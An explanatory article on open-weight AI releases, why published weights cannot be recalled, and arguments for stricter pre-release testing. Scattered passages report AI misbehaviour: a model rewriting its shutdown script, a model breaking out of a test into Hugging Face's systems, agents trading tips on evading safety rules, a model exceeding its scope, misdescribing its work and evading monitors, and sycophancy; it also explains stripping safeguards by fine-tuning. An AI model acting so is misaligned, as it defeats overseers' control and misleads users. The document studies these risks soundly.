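# Irreversible AI releases and the case for stricter testing beforehand

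## How AI models are released and tested

An AI release is irreversible when the developer cannot take it back. The main example is publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company that runs a model on its own computers can quickly change it or switch it off, but once people have downloaded the weights, their copies keep working even if the company deletes the download page. A published technique for making a model behave dangerously is just as hard to withdraw. Some AI safety researchers, and recently some developers, conclude that irreversible releases need stricter testing beforehand than hosted services do. Critics reply that such releases often add little to the risks people already face, or that if one company holds back, another will publish something similar within months.

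### Weights and what it takes to run them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long calculation. The weights are the numbers in that calculation that training adjusts. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and an algorithm changes the weights step by step to improve the outputs. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone who has these files and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge.

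People who download a model's weights can also change the model. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed the usual methods in a 2024 report on models with public weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data. Quantization stores the weights less precisely so that they take up less memory, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. These methods typically take much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch.

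Computing power is the main obstacle to running the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight they fill 405 gigabytes of memory, while Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip of that generation, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum at eight such chips, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. At the model's original precision of two bytes per weight, the number rises to eleven, and very long inputs require a twelfth. Few people own a machine like that, but cloud companies rent them out, and hosting companies run popular open models on their own hardware and sell access. Small models can need far less. According to the same paper, a reduced version of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, runs on a personal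 computer. The largest models have meanwhile kept growing. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight model according to SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026).

### From internal use to public weights

Developers have more choices than "open" and "closed". The most restrictive is to keep a model for internal use only. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by an international panel of experts, gives Google's Flamingo as an example. A company can also give access only to a few vetted partners. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026 with its Mythos model, which it kept from the public because of the model's skill at cyberattacks.

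Most people use AI through a hosted service. They type into a web page or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), and the provider's computers process every request. Some providers also offer hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads training examples and the provider trains and serves a custom version without releasing the weights. This somewhat reduces the provider's control, since, as NTIA noted, users have fine-tuned closed models through an API to get around the models' safeguards.

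In a gated download, the developer gives the weights themselves only to people it has approved, such as academic researchers, while public weights are available to anyone. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become publicly available. Before that point, a developer can update filters, cut off an account, monitor how people use the model, or shut it down. Gated download is a borderline case because the developer chooses the recipients but cannot get the files back, and access stays restricted only as long as no recipient passes on a copy.

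A developer can also move through these options in order, an approach called staged release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suggest that hosted fine-tuning could serve as a trial run before publishing weights. The developer would let customers fine-tune the model on any data and see what they try to turn it into, while still being able to change its plans. This takes time, because research on a model's social effects generally needs weeks or months at each stage, and sometimes years.

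Publishing a model's weights does not make it fully open source. Open-source software comes with what others need to rebuild it. For an AI model, this would include the training code and data, which most developers who publish weights withhold. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that outsiders cannot reproduce such a model from scratch, so the word "open" overstates how transparent these releases are. The missing parts matter much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model. Licence terms also do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence forbade military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

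### Trained-in and surrounding safeguards

Some protections against misuse are built into the weights. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, or removes dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. Other protections are separate from the model, including filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, identity checks, and bans. These run on the provider's computers, so they depend on the provider keeping control of the model. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but as Casper and colleagues observe, a user who runs the model on their own computer can trivially disable it.

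A recent test suggests how much a provider's filters can matter. In November 2026 the evaluation group Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model did so 12% of the time with the filters running and 40% of the time without them. The test covered only one behaviour in one model, but the 40% figure is the relevant one for anyone who downloads the weights.

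Safeguards trained into a model remain when its weights are released, but fine-tuning erodes them. Casper and colleagues report that when outside testers attacked the most resistant methods, the safeguards withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which is a small amount. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Filtering the training data seems to give longer-lasting protection, at least when the developer removes a whole field of knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens. Even then, the model can answer questions about that field if the user supplies a textbook.

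Closed models are also far from secure. In tests cited in the November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers respond by combining several imperfect safeguards, and the provider of a closed model can add another after an attack is discovered.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

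A dangerous-capability test is an attempt to find out, before release, whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm. Nearly all the safety policies that AI companies have published cover cyber attack and weapons of mass destruction, and some go further. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 lists four domains:

- Cyber attack: the model finds weaknesses in software, writes code to exploit them, or carries out a break-in.
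- Chemical and biological weapons: the model gives a person knowledge or practical troubleshooting that brings a weapon within reach.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to persuade or deceive people on a large scale.
- Loss of control: the model copies itself, improves itself or otherwise acts outside human direction.

Zhang describes the main methods for the weapons and cyber domains. The cheapest is an automated assessment, in which the model answers a fixed set of questions or completes a set of tasks. One example, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions from PhD-level virologists about the know-how that laboratory work requires. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but they miss the back-and-forth of a real misuse attempt. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. In a human uplift trial, as in a medical trial,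 one group works on a task with the model and a control group works without it. The difference in their results measures what the model contributed. In a trial from March 2026, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices who had only internet search. Results like this depend heavily on who takes part, how long they get and which tasks the organisers pick.

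Developers usually run the tests themselves, often hiring specialists for the red-teaming. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also evaluate advanced models. Laws in California and the European Union now require some developers to document how they manage these risks, but developers still largely decide which tests to run.

Developers use the test results to decide whether and how to release a model. By April 2026, twelve leading developers had published safety policies, most of which consist of if-then commitments. If a model's measured ability in some domain crosses a threshold, the company must add certain safeguards, restrict access to verified users, or withhold the model from the public. A company that both hosts models and publishes their weights has to make a decision about each kind of release. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most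 capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now assesses the two separately, so a model that passes for the hosted service does not automatically pass for download.

The machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state programme build weapons of mass destruction. A provider that hosts its model can accept some of this doubt because it can keep looking for dangers after launch.

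Outsiders also can't easily tell how much testing developers do. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests without publishing the results.

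### What open weights are good for

Stricter testing does harm if it delays or prevents beneficial releases, and there are serious arguments for open weights. Researchers can examine an open model's internals, retrain it and repeat each other's experiments, none of which a hosted service fully allows. Casper and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with the risks, credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a nearly state-of-the-art model.

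Privacy is a more everyday reason, because a hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient or client records to an AI company. It can also keep the same version of the model for as long as it likes and adapt it freely, for instance to a language poorly covered in the original training. With the largest models, organisations that can pay for the hardware get this control first.

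NTIA adds that open weights bring less wealthy groups into AI development and spread control of the market beyond a few large firms. The economic gain is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models specifically, so they had to reason from the large gains estimated for open-source software and open science.

Open-weight models can also help defenders. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hall (2026) reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but turned to a Chinese open-weight model after they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The episode shows that safeguards can hinder defenders, though it does not settle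 whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights overall. Zhang doubts that defenders do, at least in the short term, because an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them.

### The question in 2026

Should a developer test a model more heavily before publishing its weights than before offering it as a hosted service? Heavier testing could mean running more tests, testing versions that a capable adversary has modified, or requiring a wider margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is an open question whether some open-weight models should face special requirements. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) favors a stricter standard, under which a developer should publish weights in full only if the remaining risk is broadly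 acceptable both for the original model and for the uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions that others may make.

The matter is pressing because the most capable open-weight models now come from China and trail the best closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the lag at 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hall reports that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. If the lag is similar for cyber skills, an ability that led an American company to keep a model from the public could be available for download well within a year. Security researchers quoted in WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* say that companies using the best closed models to find and patch their own flaws may still have a lead over attackers with open ones, though that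 lead lasts only as long as the gap between the models. But Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors once capable models are freely available elsewhere.

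## What can be undone after release

A provider that finds its hosted model dangerous can respond in several ways, from monitoring users more closely to shutting the model down. A developer that has published the weights loses most of these options, and the few that remain mainly affect people who haven't yet downloaded a copy. The difference is only partial, because withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo all the harm, and public weights can become less dangerous over time.

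### What each kind of developer can do

A developer has to notice a problem before it can respond. The provider of a hosted model can search its traffic for signs of misuse. OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. A developer that has published weights can see little more than roughly how often people download them from the main sites. Casper and colleagues cite more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, but a download count doesn't show who runs the model or why. The developer has to rely on journalists, researchers or victims to report misuse.

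If a provider finds misuse, it can add or tighten a filter, and the change applies to every user. It can also train a new version to refuse more reliably. OpenAI tested its 2026 flagship, GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that testers had found earlier. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider can then retire the old model and move all its customers to the one with stronger safeguards. A developer of open weights can also publish an improved version, but users can keep the old one.

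A provider can also ban particular users or treat them more cautiously. OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and it gives its monitoring systems more context about high-risk users. But downloaded weights work without an account. A company that hosts an open model can ban a paying customer, but that customer may go to another host or, with suitable hardware, run the model privately.

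The strongest options after release are to restore an earlier version or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the model's weights can do neither, though it can delete the download page. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that deleting the page can still slow the model's spread, and that offering a safer replacement can make the original obsolete sooner.

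### A five-day reversal and a cancelled launch

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of one reversal. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

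The exposure window is the time in which a released capability can do harm before someone withdraws, supersedes or defends against it. In this case it lasted about five days from the start of the rollout, and more than half of that passed before OpenAI recognised the problem. Five days is quick for fixing a product fault, but it would be a long time if a model were helping someone break into computer systems.

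OpenAI's tests before launch had missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. It released the update because the other results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. The cause was also hard to spot beforehand, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI could correct the mistake because it still controlled the model, which, as Casper and colleagues point out, was not the case with gpt-oss-120b.

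Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had never been public when some news coverage in September 2026 suggested that the company had withdrawn it. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) described likely delays to an upcoming launch instead. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned a launch planned for October, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects, such as laziness. It fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it described its work to users. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had also been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

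OpenAI cancelled a release, so it had nothing to recall. A developer of open-weight models could have done the same, since both kinds of developer have full control until they release. They differ in what they can do about a problem they discover a week after release.

### Two attempts to withdraw public weights

Microsoft has tried at least twice to take back a model after publishing its weights. The first was WizardLM-2, a fine-tuned version of Mistral AI's open-weight model Mixtral 8x22B, which a team of Microsoft researchers in Beijing announced on 15 April 2024. Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication, after testing whether it could carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content, according to an employee in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). Microsoft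 deleted WizardLM-2 from Hugging Face and GitHub within hours of its release. On 16 April the researchers apologised and said they had "accidentally missed" the required toxicity testing, as Android Authority reported.

Those few hours were enough for the model to spread beyond Microsoft's control. Several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to the same two sites, according to the technology news site 404 Media. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, had put WizardLM-2 online just before Microsoft withdrew it, and later published its own toxicity results. The skipped test was for offensive content, so the stakes were fairly low. But people copied the model because it was new and promising, and they would have had the same reasons to copy it if Microsoft had skipped a test of whether it could help with biological weapons.

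VibeVoice, a family of text-to-speech models, stayed up for longer. Microsoft (2025) released it on 25 August 2025 and removed the text-to-speech code on 5 September, after finding that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". A programmer who kept a backup on PyPI (2025), a public library of Python software, recorded the main deletions on 4 September. Microsoft also took down the 7B model, which has about seven billion weights. The programmer had saved the models and a copy of the code from about two days before the deletions. By 6 September there was unofficial code for training VibeVoice further.

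In its first statement, Microsoft promised to keep the code offline until it was confident that nobody could use it outside its intended scope. It had no way to do this for the copies that other people held. Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models* lists a copy of the 7B model that a user uploaded on 4 September 2025. The same page includes a smaller model that Microsoft did not publish until December, so the copy was still online at least three months after the withdrawal. Another contributor converted the 7B model to work with a widely used software library, and Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* advertises up to 45 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. Microsoft probably had little legal basis for demanding that people take the copies down, because it had published the original under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files.

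The mirror page also states that Microsoft's protections survive in the copied weights, and lists a spoken notice that the audio is AI-generated, an inaudible watermark and a log of users' requests. This can't be right for the log, at least, because anyone running a private copy can leave out the logging.

Microsoft also withdrew only part of the VibeVoice family. The *VibeVoice* collection page still offers the smaller 1.5B model, which suggests that the company was trying to limit the most convincing version and had not given up on open speech models. This makes VibeVoice a weaker test of recall than a determined effort to remove every copy would be. Even so, the one large model that Microsoft removed remained easy to find.

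### Copies and modified versions

These copies were easy to find because people posted them on well-known sites, but weights are ordinary files that can spread in other ways. NTIA notes that people can share them privately or through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another and no single party controls the distribution. Mistral AI published an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent. Weights can also spread even if their developer doesn't publish them, as Meta's LLaMA weights did when they leaked in 2023.

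A mirror is an exact copy of the model on another site, so it keeps the refusals the developer trained in. A derivative is a modified version, often made to remove those refusals. Hugging Face hosts thousands of such versions, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel counts hundreds made from gpt-oss. These counts are rough because they may include the same modification several times in different file sizes, and they miss any version its maker kept private.

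Making an unrestricted version of a released model takes little money or expertise. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples and just minutes can be enough to undo even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering, although researchers are working on safeguards that are harder to remove. Most people who want an unrestricted model can simply download one that somebody else has modified.

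Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new knowledge, so how dangerous a derivative is depends mostly on what the original could do. The number of derivatives is therefore a poor measure of harm. But there is already clear evidence of some kinds of harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material.

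Withdrawing the original model has no effect on its derivatives. Casper and colleagues describe a supply chain in which open models pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often in several countries. If someone along the way introduces a harmful behaviour, it can be hard to establish who is accountable. Some methods, such as hiding an identifying mark in the weights, can help investigators trace a modified model to its source, but they do not disable it. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting, since they can be useful even though a careful person can evade them.

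### What a hosted withdrawal leaves behind

Shutting down a hosted model prevents new answers but doesn't remove the ones users already have. If the model has written working attack code or explained a difficult step in making a weapon, the user can save the answer and pass it on. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI restored the earlier model but couldn't undo any rash decisions users had made that weekend with the new one's encouragement.

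A provider may also fail to notice misuse. The design company ZURB describes how independent researchers found a swarm of OpenAI's own agents on a 25-year-old German wiki. Over more than a month, the agents had made some 18,000 posts and traded tips on getting round safety rules, without OpenAI's knowledge. When a moderator deleted their posts, they created new pages faster than he could remove them. This wasn't misuse by a customer, but a company that can overlook its own agents for a month can presumably overlook a careful attacker too. OpenAI has also acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and sometimes evaded internal monitors in tests.

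Some misuse is hard to detect because a person can split a harmful project across many conversations that each look innocent, and a filter that checks them one at a time may not flag any of them. OpenAI has been improving its safeguards' ability to use context from across conversations but hasn't solved the problem. A user with several accounts, or accounts with several providers, would be even harder to track.

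Customers may also resist losing a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that the new model felt cold. The company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Softens GPT-5 After Backlash, Restores GPT-4o, and Accelerates Shift to GPT-6*. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026 but at first left it available to developers through the API. OpenAI had retired the model for commercial reasons, and customers would probably object less if a model were proven dangerous. But in a borderline case, a provider would have to weigh uncertain evidence of harm against the complaints and lost income that withdrawing the model would bring.

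These are serious limits, but they mostly concern harm that has already happened or that nobody has noticed. A provider that notices a problem and decides to act can stop further use of a model it hosts within hours or days, unless someone has stolen the weights. A developer that has published a model's weights has no way to do this.

### How public weights become less dangerous

Publicly released weights lose some of their effect over time, partly because few people will go to much trouble to find a model. In comments to NTIA, GitHub argued that even publicly posted content is obscure by default and becomes widely available only when people discover and share it on large platforms. If those platforms remove a model, casual users may never come across it. But platforms don't always remove models consistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that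 Hugging Face took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing, while models that did much the same with President Biden stayed up. Removal also doesn't affect people who already have the files, and someone planning a serious attack is more likely than most to have kept them.

Hardware is a stronger constraint for the largest models because most of their users rely on commercial data centres. NTIA suggests that legal measures such as takedown requests therefore work better against very large or heavily used models, since the authorities can approach a limited number of companies. A government or a wealthy criminal group could still buy its own machines. The constraint also weakens as chips improve and as developers fit similar abilities into smaller models.

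Better defences can make a released capability less useful even if every copy survives. This is clearest in cybersecurity, where an attack that depends on a particular software flaw stops working once users install the fix. In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026) guesses in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the alarm has brought more people and money into patching the internet, though he expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

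A security fix can help attackers. Firefox is an open-source browser, and its programmers publish the code for a fix before the finished update reaches users. In the meantime, an attacker can study the change, work out what the flaw was and exploit it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could do this for six Firefox releases. It produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each, so hardware is hardly an obstacle. An old model therefore doesn't necessarily become harmless when programmers fix the flaws of its day, because attackers can use it to exploit the flaws that later fixes reveal. Defenders gain lasting protection only if they get updates to users before attackers can exploit the flaws, or if new software has fewer flaws that the old model can exploit.

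Biological dangers may fade more slowly still, because human bodies can't be patched like software. In the speculative essay *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) argues that safety improvements don't reach models already in circulation, and that help with a biological weapon could be just as deadly in 2035 as it is today. But an attacker also needs materials, which society can restrict without changing the model. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to turn a model's instructions into a pathogen even if the weights stayed available forever.

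## Why irreversible release is said to need more testing

A developer can't withdraw published weights, so its last full chance to prevent harm comes before the release. People who call for stricter testing start from this fact, but they need several other claims to reach their conclusion:

1. A capable model may have a dangerous capability that its developer hasn't noticed.
2. A provider that discovers such a danger in a hosted model can patch or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights cannot.
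3. An unnoticed danger therefore tends to do more harm when the weights are public.
4. Testing before release catches some of these dangers, but it costs money and delays the model's benefits.
5. A developer should accept a higher cost of testing where the tests prevent more harm.

Conclusion: a developer should test a model more heavily before publishing its weights than before offering the same model as a hosted service.

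Defenders of open models often grant that nobody can recall public weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* also grants that open models may be impossible to withdraw. The disagreement is mostly about how much testing can achieve and what its drawbacks are.

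### Who makes the argument

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They wrote that publishing a model has no "undo" function, and that malicious users have good reason not to install a corrected version. They concluded that a developer planning to publish a highly capable model should assess its risks more thoroughly than it otherwise would, with additional red-teaming, internal testing and staged release.

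Seger and colleagues also wanted developers to consider how other people could modify the model. One of their examples was Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter users could remove by deleting a single line of code. Its developer, Stability AI, later took inappropriate content out of the training data instead. The researchers recommended letting red-teamers fine-tune a model before its release, because testing only the original version could miss what a modified one would do.

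They thought that open release had done more good than harm up to then, and they did not say that any existing model was too dangerous to publish. They expected that some future models would be too dangerous, at least at first, but that these might become safe to publish as society's defences improved.

Casper and colleagues provide much of the technical support for the premises. They argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant training can at most make removing them onerous. Casper also contributed to *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that draws the conclusion about testing more directly. Paskov and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices, which mostly developed around closed models, don't account for the distinct risks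 of open ones. Of the 37 open-weight model families they reviewed, all released from 2025 to April 2026, only one met all four of the practices they propose, and most met none.

Some developers of open models accept the argument too. Thinking Machines, an American company, released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes release as irreversible and safety testing as imperfect but essential, and proposes widening access in stages, only when the evidence supports it. The company hasn't yet settled what evidence should be enough to move to the next stage.

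### The exposure window in numbers

In a simple model, the harm that testing prevents is proportional to the length of the exposure window. Let *p* be the chance that an AI model has an undetected dangerous capability, *h* the harm that capability would cause per month, and *W* the exposure window in months. The expected harm is *p* × *h* × *W*. If a test catches a share *d* of such cases, and the developer fixes or withholds the AI model whenever it does, the test prevents *d* × *p* × *h* × *W* of expected harm.

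All the numbers below are invented. They describe the same model released in two ways, and only the exposure window differs.

| | Hosted model | Public weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of an undetected dangerous capability (*p*) | 5% | 5% |
| Harm per month (*h*) | 100 units | 100 units |
| Exposure window (*W*) | 0.5 months | 24 months |
| Expected harm without the test | 2.5 units | 120 units |
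| Share of cases the test catches (*d*) | 40% | 40% |
| Expected harm the test prevents | 1 unit | 48 units |

Suppose that running the test delays the release and so loses 20 units of benefit. The developer should skip the test for the hosted model, where it would prevent only 1 unit of harm, but run it before publishing the weights, where it would prevent 48. With these numbers, the test prevents 2 units of harm for each month of exposure, so it is worth running whenever exposure lasts more than ten months.

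The model leaves a lot out. Harm per month would probably differ between the two kinds of release. It could be higher for public weights, since users can remove the refusals, or lower for a very large model that few people can afford to run. Harm is also unlikely to be steady. With biological weapons, nearly all the expected harm could come from a small chance of one catastrophe.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay from shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, estimates the harm from releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It puts the expected toll at around 100,000 more deaths a year than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability. Most of this comes from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed around 30 million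 people. Exactly 0.1% would give only 30,000 expected deaths, so the total depends on a higher chance or on deadlier pandemics. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, largely because nobody knows how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

The same essay nevertheless concludes that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. It puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and argues that open weights would help outside researchers reduce it. That judgement is very speculative. The essay still calls it unacceptable for a company not to test effectively for the biological risk. A person can therefore favour stricter testing without wanting to keep powerful models closed.

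### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

In 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, turned the argument into a procedure for deciding on releases. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies only to open-weight models whose capabilities in risky domains approach or match the best available. It covers misuse and accidents, but the two organizations left out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

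The framework asks developers to consider four things together:

- Deployment environment: where people will run the model, for what purposes, and under what rules and oversight.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, careless operators and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do without safeguards, especially any ability without which an attack would fail.
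- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or the screening of DNA orders.

The risk a release creates depends on the environment, the threats and the capability. A release crosses the threshold when that risk exceeds what society's resilience allows it to absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore become acceptable later, as Seger and colleagues also expected.

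Concordia AI and Z.AI set a lower capability threshold for open weights because publication removes the protections of a hosted service and brings new threats. A hosted service can offer a fairly dangerous capability with less risk if account checks, filters and monitoring stop much of the misuse. An open release reaches every kind of user at once, from people who rely on ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to the developer's, and the most skilled can pass unrestricted versions on to the rest. Developers should therefore judge an open model by the most a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning.

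A developer could run the same tests before hosting a model and before publishing its weights and still reach different decisions, because a result that is acceptable for a hosted service may be too high for a download. Under the framework, a developer should also run new tests when the kind of release changes, so one that has tested a model for hosting can't rely on those results alone when deciding whether to publish the weights.

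After the assessment, the developer places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions, and the developer may publish the weights with proper documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer restricts or stages the release. It might give access to vetted researchers, or host the model while it continues to evaluate whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. A developer who learns only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone can't reverse the release and has to rely on hosting platforms, defenders and others to respond.

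In practice, hosted and open models differ most in the yellow zone. The provider of a hosted model can often manage a yellow-zone risk with identity checks and filters while still serving the public. At the same level of risk, the developer of an open model keeps the full weights back. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 this way, giving vetted security partners access first and publishing the weights last. Lee found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, so a staged release doesn't necessarily keep a useful cyber capability out of attackers' hands.

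The framework leaves developers a lot of discretion. They make an overall judgement across the four dimensions, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones. Resilience is especially hard for a developer to judge because it depends on hospitals, software companies and governments, and a company that wants to publish has an incentive to be optimistic about all of them. However, the framework limits the burden of testing by reserving the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones. Much lighter measures apply to models well below that level.

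### Where the argument can fail

Testing prevents harm only if it finds the danger. In the invented example, if the test caught 10% of dangerous cases instead of 40%, it would prevent only 12 units of harm from public weights, which would no longer justify the 20 units lost to the delay. The break-even point is about 17%. Nobody knows the figure for real tests, because nobody can count the dangers they have missed. There are reasons to worry that it is low. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

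Models with public weights may be especially hard to test. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* argues that reviewers of a closed model can examine a definite product, while an open model "begins a different life once published". This is a fair objection to testing only the version that the developer ships. Testers can partly address it by modifying the model themselves. For example, Thinking Machines trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no new help with weapons or cyber tasks. But testers can't anticipate everything that thousands of users will try.

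In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) responds to the related claim that reviewing safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. He points out that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and argues that developers should install them anyway. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a provider can still cut off a customer who has fine-tuned a hosted model. His stronger point is that a safeguard can be worth having even if some people remove it, since many users never will.

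Weak tests also do little to make publishing safer. If a test catches only 10% of dangerous cases, 108 of the 120 units of expected harm remain. A developer that distrusts its tests has less reason to pay for more of them and more reason to withhold the weights or release them in stages.

Delay may also do more harm than its supporters suppose. If it did 60 units of harm in the example, even the test that prevents 48 would do more harm than good. For instance, defenders may have to wait for a model they need. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this possibility mathematically. A state agency or organised criminal group may be able to steal a model's weights, copy its abilities or use a comparable foreign model, while a small organisation defending its own computers often can't. Withholding the weights could then delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

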